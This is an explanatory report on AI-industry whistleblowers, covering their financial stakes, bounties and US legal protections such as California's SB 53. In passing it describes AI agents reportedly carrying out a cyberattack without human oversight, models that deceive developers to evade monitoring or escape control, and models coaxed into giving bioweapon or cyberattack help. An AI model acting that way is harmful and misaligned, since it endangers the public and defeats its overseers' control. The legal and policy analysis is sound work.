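Reich was asking about moral credibility, and Coxon hurt his own. But owning OpenAI shares makes his warning slightly more believable. If governments slowed AI development as he wanted, OpenAI would probably be worth less, so for two months he had been arguing against his own financial interest. A shareholder in OpenAI might gain from damaging Anthropic alone, but he attacked both companies. Giving the shares away is also a sacrifice, but he promised it only after he was ridiculed, so it is weaker evidence of what he believed in September.

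Coxon also hasn't yet made the donation he promised. He may have to wait for a tender offer or for OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027, before he can sell the shares. The groups he chooses would receive more if OpenAI prospers in the meantime. He now plans to work for a nonprofit, perhaps on AI safety, so he could end up in a field that his gift helped to fund. This is far from bribery, but an outsider would want to know which groups he picks.

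### Aschenbrenner's hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the most prominent investor among former AI insiders. Before joining OpenAI, he worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting very rapid progress in AI (Fortune, 2025). He then started a hedge fund with the same name.

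PYMNTS's *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet* put the fund at $1.5 billion in 2025. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. It bought shares in companies that might benefit from AI, such as chip makers and power suppliers, and bet against industries that AI might hurt. It returned 47 per cent after fees in the first half of 2025, compared with 6 per cent for the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

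Aschenbrenner's fund reported a gain of 439 per cent for the first half of 2026 and held $45 billion at its peak, with eight employees, according to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*. The fund had borrowed heavily, and when AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more money. It had to sell nearly all its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm. Days earlier, Aschenbrenner had been asking investors for fresh capital. Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026) reports that the fund shrank to about $10 billion, most of it in private companies.

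Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was up 88.5 per cent for the year to September, despite losing 65 per cent between July and September. International Business Times UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) explains that £100 becomes £539 after gaining 439 per cent, and about £189 after then losing 65 per cent. Someone who invested at the end of June would have lost nearly two-thirds of their money. These figures leave out October, when AI shares fell again. They also don't show what Aschenbrenner himself has earned, because most of the gains and losses in a hedge fund normally belong to its investors.

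Aschenbrenner's fortune is a reason to doubt only some of what he has said. He wrote his memo about OpenAI's weak security in 2023, when he was an employee with no fund and a lot to lose by annoying his managers. When he published his essay "Situational Awareness", he already had a financial reason to persuade people that AI would advance quickly, because he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that same month that he was starting an investment firm. That doesn't make the essay wrong, but it is a reason to judge it on its arguments and not on his sincerity.

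Aschenbrenner's current opinions deserve more suspicion. Anthropic was his fund's largest private holding before its shares began trading, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*, and he has called the company "shockingly cheap". He is also married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, according to Hindustan Times. Outsiders should give very little weight to a report from him that Anthropic's security was excellent, but they should take him seriously if he reported that it was terrible, because doing so would probably cost him money.

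The fund's results also can't show whether he was right to warn that a foreign government could steal OpenAI's secrets, because they depended on investors' enthusiasm for AI and not on OpenAI's security. The fund made money while investors were enthusiastic and nearly collapsed when they became less so for a few weeks.

### Jobs paid for by donors

Working for a donor-funded nonprofit is a more ordinary next step. Daniel Kokotajlo is executive director of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. In September 2025 the project reported a recent grant of $1.44 million from that fund and another $3.05 million from private donors. It also asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to keep operating until the end of 2026 and make up to five job offers. These sums pay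 for the whole organisation and are not Kokotajlo's income.

Devin Kim, who is suing xAI, works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches AI risks and campaigns about them. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has also been a safety adviser to xAI, which makes it harder to see the job simply as a reward from the company's opponents. Kim's salary does not appear to be public. Timnit Gebru started her own research institute in 2021, a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from several foundations.

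Joe Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR in late August 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so he had already left Anthropic when he called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Endorsing it was therefore less risky for him than for a current employee, but he still had first-hand knowledge of the company.

Critics suspect, with some reason, that these nonprofit jobs reward people for being alarmed. A donor who worries about extinction is unlikely to keep funding a forecaster who has concluded that the danger is tiny. This can distort what the public hears even if nobody lies, because people who stop worrying may move on to other work. But staff at AI companies face the opposite pressure, since someone who becomes convinced that the company should stop building its product will find it hard to stay. Anyone who discounts the nonprofits' researchers for this reason should also discount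 the companies' researchers.

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers before he had his present job, so the job cannot explain the refusal unless he already expected something like it. The job is more relevant to forecasts he has made since.

The money behind these jobs also depends on AI companies doing well. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has directed about $7 billion to various causes since 2014, mostly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Next Web reports that the next large source is equity in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems many of the grant recipients examine. It warns that a fall in AI shares would therefore shrink the budget for auditing AI just when the need for audits grew. That need might grow if companies short of money cut their safety work, but it might shrink if shares fell because the technology disappointed,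 since there would be less to audit.

This arrangement is a conflict of interest, but a slightly different one from the one Coxon's critics describe. A donor with shares in Anthropic loses money if the company has to stop training models, so the obvious temptation would be to fund critics who are gentle with Anthropic and avoid those who want it shut down.

### Getting back into the industry

Few companies can train a frontier model, so a researcher whom they all refuse to hire has to leave that kind of work. This can happen without a formal blacklist, because hiring managers can learn from the news who has spoken out. But some AI insiders who speak up stay in the industry. Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left in May 2024, joined Anthropic within weeks. Shane Jones stayed at Microsoft. Coxon said at Stanford that he might go back to an AI company one day. He said he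 still wasn't sure he had been right to leave, because he might have done more good by staying and switching to safety research.

A company may be glad to hire a rival's critic. It will be much more wary of hiring someone whose last employer accused them of mishandling secrets, as OpenAI accused Korbak, Balesni and Wang, because it has no good way to check the accusation and can easily hire someone else.

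### Talks, books and backers

Frances Haugen, a famous technology whistleblower, has given many talks since 2021, published a memoir, *The Power of One*, in 2023, and started a nonprofit to make social media safer. Her book advance and the speaking fees she has actually received don't appear to be public. Speakers' agencies often advertise price ranges for well-known people, but these are sales estimates and don't show what anyone paid or how many talks were free.

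Politico reported in October 2021 that the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar was helping Haugen with press and government relations in Europe. The year before, Omidyar's foundation had given $150,000 to Whistleblower Aid, the nonprofit that provided her lawyers. Haugen told the New York Times that she did not need the money herself because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. If so, she is less likely to have had a financial motive, but her case is also weak evidence of what an ordinary employee could afford to do.

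A book can also cost its author money. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in 2025. Meta then obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped her from promoting it, because her 2017 severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. The British MP Louise Haigh later told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said that she had signed the agreement voluntarily and had not yet had to pay anything.

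No outlet appears to have reported a speaking fee for Coxon, at Stanford or anywhere else. A communications firm arranged some of his interviews, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, but American news programmes don't normally pay their guests. No fees seem to have been published for Kokotajlo or Kim either.

Paid talks create pressure to exaggerate, even if the original disclosure was honest. Organisers usually book whistleblowers to tell the story that made them famous, which becomes less interesting with each telling. Speakers may get more invitations if they add a more frightening prediction, and none if they decide that their first account was exaggerated. It is also hard to tell a room full of admirers that you were wrong. Speakers can respond to these pressures without noticing, by keeping the lines that get a reaction and forgetting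 the qualifications.

The simplest defence against exaggeration is to require separate evidence for anything a whistleblower adds after starting to give paid talks. Haugen's speaking fees don't affect what her documents prove, because the documents stay the same however often she describes them. A warning based on memory or opinion is easier to exaggerate.

Coxon's statements became harsher over the autumn. In September he told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. At Stanford he accused the leading companies of giving only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep employees from leaving in large numbers. Ten days later he told the news agency AFP that Anthropic planned to let its AI start building its own successors as early as 2027, and that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of that year. There is no sign that anyone paid him for these statements, so it would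 be unfair to attribute the change to fees. He may have learned more, grown angrier or become used to speaking in public. He had left the company two months earlier, so it isn't obvious how he would know its current plans, and his claim about them needs support from someone who still works there.

### Whether later income discredits a claim

Money can motivate a disclosure only if the person expected it, or at least hoped for it, beforehand. If someone signed a book contract or was promised a job the week before resigning, that would be very relevant to their motive. Critics who add up a whistleblower's later income usually don't check whether the person expected or hoped for it.

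The careers of the most famous whistleblowers are a misleading guide to what an insider could have expected to earn by going public, because the public forgets the less successful ones or never hears of them. Suppose an insider would certainly lose $1 million in shares by going public and would have a 5 per cent chance of earning $2 million from talks and a book. The expected income would be only $100,000, so someone who cared only about money would stay quiet.

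But this defence gets weaker over time. In 2020 an AI researcher had very little reason to think that criticising an employer would lead to fame. An insider in December 2026 has seen tens of millions of people read Coxon's thread and knows that donors will pay for certain kinds of work, so future whistleblowers will find it harder to argue that they never thought about fame or money. They can make their position clearer by publishing any job offers, contracts and shareholdings when they speak out.

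Whether a whistleblower's financial stake would rise or fall in value if people listened to the warning often matters more than the stake's size. But a warning about AI can persuade people that the technology will be extremely powerful, which may attract investors, or that governments should hold it back, which would probably frighten them. The table gives a rough guess at how each belief would affect four sources of income.

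| Source of income | If governments slowed AI development | If people believed AI was powerful but changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon's OpenAI shares | Probably falls | Probably rises |
| Aschenbrenner's AI investments | Probably falls | Probably rises |
| Kokotajlo's donor-funded post | Hard to predict | Probably safe |
| Fees for talks about AI risk | May fall once people feel safer | Probably rises |

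Some people think predictions of doom are a kind of marketing because of what the right-hand column shows. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion ten weeks after Coxon said publicly that its staff feared their own product. Their fear evidently didn't deter investors, but that doesn't mean it attracted them.

The bottom two rows show a different problem, which is that someone who earns a living by warning about a danger may do best if people keep worrying and nobody fixes it. The same is true of burglar-alarm salesmen and some charities. This incentive is a good reason to look for evidence from someone else, but it doesn't show that the danger is made up.

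#### What experiments on payment have found

Few experiments seem to have tested directly whether payment makes people less likely to believe a whistleblower. The nearest evidence concerns witnesses in criminal trials. In *The Effects of Accomplice Witnesses and Jailhouse Informants on Jury Decision Making* (2008), Jeffrey Neuschatz and colleagues gave people the transcript of a trial in which a witness testified that the defendant had confessed. Half of the transcripts also showed that the witness had received something in return, such as a reward or a lighter sentence. This made no difference to the verdicts, even though prisoners have a strong reason to invent a confession if reporting one can get them out early.

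That seems to conflict with the study of fraternity and sorority members, who found whistleblowers less credible if their motives were selfish. But those participants learned what the motive was. The mock jurors had to work out that a reward might have influenced the witness, and in one of the two experiments they tended to attribute the testimony to the witness's character rather than the deal. People may therefore worry too little about payment when they read about it in passing, and too much once somebody has told them that a whistleblower is greedy. If so, a company's lawyers can badly damage a whistleblower's credibility just by drawing attention to a payment.

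Other experiments have tested whether rewards make people more willing to report. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo ran a laboratory game in which an employee could report a manager who broke the law at the public's expense. Rewards made people considerably more likely to report and did little to reduce their concern about what others would think of them. *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different rules. It found that offering money could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when the misconduct was serious enough to offend people morally.

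Both results may be right, since the first came from a game with small sums and the second from people's predictions of what they would do. Neither study involved anyone with millions of dollars in shares. The second result is a reason to be careful about offering small payments to AI insiders, because someone who believes that lives are at stake may find a small payment insulting, though it would still help pay for a lawyer.

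### Income and health afterwards

Famous cases give a misleading picture of how whistleblowers usually fare. In *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999), Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe studied American whistleblowers from many kinds of workplace. Roughly two-thirds said they had lost their jobs or had to retire early, and a similar share said their finances had severely declined. Many also described depression or anxiety. People who had suffered may have been more willing to take part, so these proportions are probably too high for whistleblowers in general.

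Peter van der Velden and colleagues compared 27 Dutch whistleblowers with other groups, including cancer patients, in *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (2019). About 85 per cent of the whistleblowers had severe or very severe symptoms, such as anxiety, depression, distrust or trouble sleeping, and nearly half reached clinical levels. The sample is tiny, and a study done after these people spoke out can't show how healthy they were before, but the difference between the groups is still large enough to worry about.

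Whistleblowers who receive a great deal of money may still regret the experience. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello interviewed 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. All of them had received a share of the money the government recovered, and the median share was about $3 million. Thirteen reported health problems that they attributed to stress, and several described divorce or other serious trouble at home. Many thought the payment was small compared with the years they had spent on the case and the damage to their careers.

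No comparable study of AI insiders exists yet. They may do better financially than most whistleblowers, because donors are interested in them and their skills are in demand. Publicity on Coxon's scale is also unusual, and may bring strains that the older studies didn't measure. The Standard reports that it had taken a toll on him by November and that he occasionally stared into space, although he said he felt fine and was more scared about the state of the world than about his own life.

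### Official bounties

Official bounties are supposed to pay whistleblowers for being right, unlike talks and donor-funded jobs, which pay for attention or for being useful to a cause. The best-known programme, run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected if their original information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Between 2012 and mid-2025, it awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

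SEC whistleblower awards have averaged about $5 million each, but a few very large ones pull the average up. One person received $279 million in 2023, about an eighth of the total. Most people who send the SEC a tip receive nothing. In the 2023 financial year it received more than 18,000 tips and made awards to 68 people. Most of those awards were for tips from earlier years, and many tips are hopeless, so an insider with good documents has better odds than 68 in 18,000.

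#### Whether bounties bring out fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who uncovered frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed about 17 per cent of the cases, more than either the SEC or the auditors. The share was 41 per cent in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. Health care companies sell a great deal to the government, and American law lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

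This is good but not conclusive evidence that rewards matter, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. Its staff may, for example, find fraud easier to see or harder to forgive. The study found no sign that the stronger rewards had led to more frivolous suits, which is encouraging because the main objection to bounties is that they would prompt many false accusations.

#### When a bounty is worth the risk

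Suppose an employee at an AI company can prove a violation that would bring a penalty of $20 million, and expects a 20 per cent share. The award would be $4 million. If reporting would certainly cost the employee $2 million in shares and pay, the chance of an award has to be at least 50 per cent for the employee to break even, since half of $4 million is $2 million. In general:

break-even chance of payment = expected loss ÷ (share × penalty)

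If a lawyer takes a third of the award, the employee gets about $2.7 million and needs a 75 per cent chance of an award to break even. Waiting several years for the money raises the break-even chance further. The SEC accepts anonymous tips through a lawyer. If anonymity cut the chance of losing the $2 million to one half, the expected loss would be $1 million and the break-even chance, before the lawyer's fee, would fall to 25 per cent.

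High pay at AI companies makes it harder for bounties to offset what a whistleblower loses. If an employee would lose $10 million in shares and had a 50 per cent chance of receiving 20 per cent of the penalty, the penalty would have to reach $100 million for the expected award to cover the loss. Bounties sized for ordinary businesses may therefore do little for senior researchers at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. They would be more attractive to a contractor or a recent recruit with few shares. Most people who report wrongdoing also care about things other than money, so a bounty could still help by making it less financially ruinous to report.

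#### Rewards and false reports

A larger reward brings in more true reports, but it also gives people a stronger reason to make false ones. The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati examined this trade-off in *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), which considers both what whistleblowers lose by reporting and the risk of false reports. A reward has to be large enough to make up for those losses, but if it is too large and the authorities can't reliably tell true reports from false ones, it may do more harm than good.

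False reports lead to penalties for innocent companies, and they can also make it harder to deter companies from breaking the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is $20 million, and that a company has a 60 per cent chance of paying it if it breaks the law and a 10 per cent chance if it doesn't. Breaking the law then adds $10 million to its expected penalties. Now suppose a bigger bounty for whistleblowers raises the chance to 70 per cent for a company that breaks the law, but false reports raise it to 30 per cent for one that doesn't. The authorities catch more offenders, but breaking the law now adds only $8 million. A company that stood to gain $9 million from the violation would obey the law under the smaller bounty and break it under the larger one.

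The SEC reduces this danger by paying awards only after a successful case, and an invented story will rarely survive an investigation with access to the company's records. Bounties therefore give people a better incentive to tell the truth than fame does, because a false story can bring in fees and followers for years without anyone checking it. But someone seeking a bounty, unlike a worried employee, has an incentive to let a fraud grow before reporting it, since a larger penalty means a larger award.

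#### Where there is no penalty to share

These calculations all assume that somebody broke a law. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that people could trick its new model into planning devastating cyberattacks. To keep up with its rivals, the company releases the model with safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. If it is legal, there is no penalty, so a whistleblower entitled to 30 per cent of any penalty would receive nothing.

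Anthropic's listing may help whistleblowers a little here. The SEC can penalize a company that misleads investors about something important whether or not its shares trade on an exchange, but a listed company has to publish far more about its business and risks. A false statement about safety testing in those disclosures might lead to a penalty, and a whistleblower could receive part of the money. But the bounty would be for exposing the false statement, so a company that honestly told investors it was building something dangerous would owe nothing.

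Coxon's warning would therefore have earned him no bounty even if it were entirely true. A government could offer a fixed payment for information about serious danger, whether or not anyone had broken a law. But it would have to decide which warnings deserved the money without a court's verdict to rely on, and paying for frightening forecasts would encourage more of them. It would be safer to pay for facts an inspector can check, such as a test the company skipped or a result it hid.

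## What United States law protects today

Most American employers can fire people for any reason or none, so whistleblowers are protected only if a law makes an exception. No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research group LawAI, describes a patchwork of laws in which railway workers and food packers have their own federal protections. AI staff have no such protections, so they depend mostly on state law and on federal laws written for other purposes.

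Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests models for a large frontier developer. She finds that an unreleased model, with a little coaxing, gives expert help with making a biological weapon. Her managers know this and decide to release the model anyway. The company has described the results honestly and its published safety policy permits the release, so as far as she can tell nobody is breaking the law. She wants to warn someone without losing her job.

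### SB 53

The best protection for a whistleblower at an AI company is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026. Its protection depends on the whistleblower's employer and job, the danger they report and the person they tell.

Her employer has to be a "frontier developer", meaning it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. The count includes later fine-tuning. Once a company is a frontier developer, the whistleblower section also covers dangers from its smaller general-purpose models. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

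The act protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Our engineer almost certainly qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified, and neither would a recruiter who came across an alarming email. The act does not protect contractors either, because lawmakers removed them before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments.

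The act's limit to the safety team is hard to justify, because people outside that team can also notice dangers. Covering more of them would put few secrets at risk, since the act only protects reports to officials and managers.

#### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

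- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's discovery fits the first of these. The act excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, so the company might argue that the model only repeated what anyone could find in a library. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is "specific and substantial", so she can turn out to be wrong and still be protected. But a general belief that AI may kill everyone would probably not be specific enough.

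Many serious harms don't meet the test. In a comment on an earlier draft, LawAI imagined a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final text probably still excludes this example, because it names only other kinds of weapon. If a chatbot harmed thousands of teenagers one at a time, the harm would not count as a single incident. The test is also one reason it is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected an employee who foresaw July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents did carry out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the employee would have needed good reason to expect dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

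#### Reports that the company broke the act

A covered employee can also report a violation of SB 53 itself without having to show that anyone was in danger. The act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

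This may be the more useful part of the law for whistleblowers. If a company's framework promises a certain test and managers skip it, an employee can name the broken rule and an inspector can look for the missing results. But it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible, and it doesn't help our engineer, because her company followed its framework.

#### Whom she may tell

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They may use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists, external evaluators such as METR, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office accepts incident reports from the public.

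A frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent these reports. The ban covers only reports to the recipients listed in the law, although whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government describe it as a ban on agreements that stop employees "speaking publicly".

Who receives a disclosure could matter to people like Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. A researcher's disclosure to a board member or senior executive may qualify for protection if the researcher had reasonable cause to believe that it revealed a catastrophic danger or a violation. Telling METR about the same danger would not qualify, even if the company had asked the researcher to work with METR.

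Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share reports and responses each quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. Safety staff need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a stricter standard. A company could therefore lawfully fire an employee who used the channel sincerely but on poor grounds.

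#### What she could win

If the company fired the whistleblower, she could ask a court for a temporary order, such as one reinstating her while the case continued. The court would have to consider whether the firing might scare her colleagues out of speaking up. The order would stay in force during an appeal. If she won the case, the court could make the company pay her legal fees.

Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower could get damages under SB 53. A Bloomberg Government article criticizes the act for not explicitly allowing compensation for lost income or distress. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, written for employers, says that employees may seek damages for any harm. The act doesn't mention damages, but its remedies are in addition to those in other laws, so a sensible lawyer would bring other claims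 alongside it.

SB 53 also has a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which lawmakers cut from $10 million. But the penalty is for breaching a large developer's publishing and reporting duties, not for retaliation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

Nobody outside the government knows how often employees have used California's SB 53. Their reports are exempt from public records requests, and the attorney general doesn't have to start publishing anonymised annual figures until 2027. The law may also face a challenge, because in December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, but SB 53 doesn't apply where valid federal law overrides it.

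### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers far more people than SB 53 because it protects employees throughout the state, not only safety staff. Employers may not retaliate against employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. The protection covers reports to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, and testimony to a public body holding an inquiry (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, 2024).

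The section applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, which matters for safety researchers. It also protects people the employer wrongly suspects of reporting, people who refuse to take part in a violation, and employees whose relatives have reported one. An employee who wins can recover lost pay, legal fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. That penalty is tiny for a company worth a trillion dollars, so lost pay and shares would usually matter much more.

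But section 1102.5 protects only reports of legal violations. It doesn't cover our engineer, who wants to report a danger but doesn't believe that anyone has broken a law. LawAI considered this the most important gap in California's protection before SB 53.

Under SB 53, employees the act doesn't cover can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of it. If a pretraining researcher learned that the company had skipped a test its framework required, California law would protect a report to the attorney general. But if the same researcher learned about the biological weapons results and no law had been broken, neither statute would protect a report.

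### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which the state broadened in 2022, protects people who report an activity that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They don't have to work on safety, and the law sets no minimum number of casualties. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors.

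Section 740 lets people report to a supervisor or a public body, which includes legislators and regulators. Before going outside the company, an employee must normally try in good faith to tell the employer, with exceptions, for example, if the employee reasonably fears that the employer would destroy evidence. An employee who wins can get the job back, lost pay and legal fees. The court can also add a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was malicious.

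New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, had no separate whistleblower section when the governor signed it in December 2025, so section 740 of the state's Labor Law is the main protection for AI staff there.

Illinois has a similar rule in its general Whistleblower Act, which applies in every industry. LawAI explains that the act protects employees who believe in good faith that something their employer does poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. California's AI whistleblower law, perhaps the most famous, protects ordinary employees less than these two states' laws do when they see a danger that breaks no law. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, and employees there can't simply choose another state's law.

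### Securities law

The main federal laws that might help AI insiders were written to protect investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars publicly traded companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a violation of SEC rules. Employees can report to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. An employee fired for reporting has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can win reinstatement and back pay. The employer can't use an arbitration clause signed in advance to keep the case out of court.

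Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, and Anthropic joined them in November 2026. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, scheduled its listing for 12 June 2026, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. OpenAI is still private. Listing gives employees some new protection, but only if their concern is about what the company told its investors. Our engineer might have a case if her employer had assured shareholders that its models could not help anyone make biological weapons, but she has none because it described the danger honestly.

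The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and can apply to private companies, because they also sell securities. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that its protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. An employee who tells a manager first, as most insiders do, and loses the job before contacting the SEC isn't covered.

#### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

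Under SEC Rule 21F-17, no one may hinder a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

OpenAI insiders relied on this rule in July 2024, when they complained to the SEC about the company's contracts. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations, required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff waive any whistleblower award. If the contracts said this, they look like a fairly clear violation of the rule, even if OpenAI never enforced them.

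The complaint attracted attention in Congress. On 1 August 2024, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI with concerns that its NDAs might hinder whistleblowing (Cleary Gottlieb, *Whistleblowing in Focus*, 2026).

The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI or any finding about the complaint. Outsiders can infer very little from this about the complaint's merits, because the SEC usually keeps investigations confidential and often closes them without saying so. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the SEC has brought fewer Rule 21F-17 cases under the Trump administration. The law firm still advises companies to check their contracts, partly because a later administration could bring cases over what they do now.

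### Trade secrets

Whistleblowers can also be sued over the information they disclose. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects them from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. They must do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

SB 53 forbids the company to punish our engineer for telling the attorney general about the model. But the federal immunity may not cover any trade secrets in her report, because she doesn't suspect a violation of law. She might argue that suing her would itself be retaliation, though no court seems to have considered this. It would be safer for her to describe what the model can do and leave out how the company built it.

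California's section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. An AI company may well argue that almost everything in its test logs is a trade secret.

The table shows how the main laws would treat a report like hers.

| Law | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Whom the employee may tell | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic, but only for safety staff | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, or covered colleague able to investigate | Court order and legal fees; damages unclear |
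| California section 1102.5 | No | Government agency, manager, colleague able to investigate, or public inquiry | Lost pay, legal fees, penalty up to $10,000 |
| New York section 740 | Yes, if substantial and specific | Supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty up to $10,000 |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if substantial and specific | Supervisor or government agency | Reinstatement and lost pay |
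| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | Federal agency, member of Congress or supervisor | Reinstatement and back pay |
| Dodd-Frank | No | SEC | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | Government official or lawyer, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims |

### Talking to the press or posting online

None of these laws lists journalists or social media as protected channels for reporting. An employee who gives information to a newspaper or posts it online usually has much less protection than one who takes the same information to an agency. The First Amendment doesn't protect employees from retaliation by private employers, because it restricts only the government.

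Boeing fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's financial controls. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because the press is not on the law's list of recipients for protected reports. The court would presumably have ruled differently if they had given the same information to the SEC.

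Federal labour law sometimes protects employees who complain together in public about their working conditions, but it may not cover a warning about AI. The protection also depends on an agency that is willing and able to enforce it. In 2022 SpaceX fired engineers who had written an open letter criticising Elon Musk's sexual remarks. The National Labor Relations Board took up their case but dropped it in February 2026 after another agency claimed jurisdiction over SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*.

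An employee who reports to an agency and then speaks publicly is still protected for the report. But the employer can say that it fired the employee for speaking publicly, and a court would have to decide which was the reason. Coxon avoided part of this problem by resigning before he posted, so Anthropic could no longer fire him. He still had to avoid revealing anything his confidentiality agreement covered.

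### How an employee proves retaliation in California

Employers rarely write down that they are firing someone for complaining, so the result often depends on who has to prove what. California's rules are unusually favourable to employees. SB 53 sets out a test with two steps, and courts use the same one for section 1102.5:

1. The employee has to show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. It need not have been the only reason, or even the main one.
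2. The employer then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

"Clear and convincing" means highly probable, not just more likely than not. Suppose our engineer's employer says that it fired her for using disappearing messages. The jury finds that her report played some part in the decision, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company would have fired her over the messages alone. That would be enough to prove the company's defence under the usual civil standard, but not under California's higher one, so the company would lose there.

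The second step is therefore very important when an employer finds a genuine but minor violation, because the employer has to prove that it would have fired someone who committed the same violation but had never complained.

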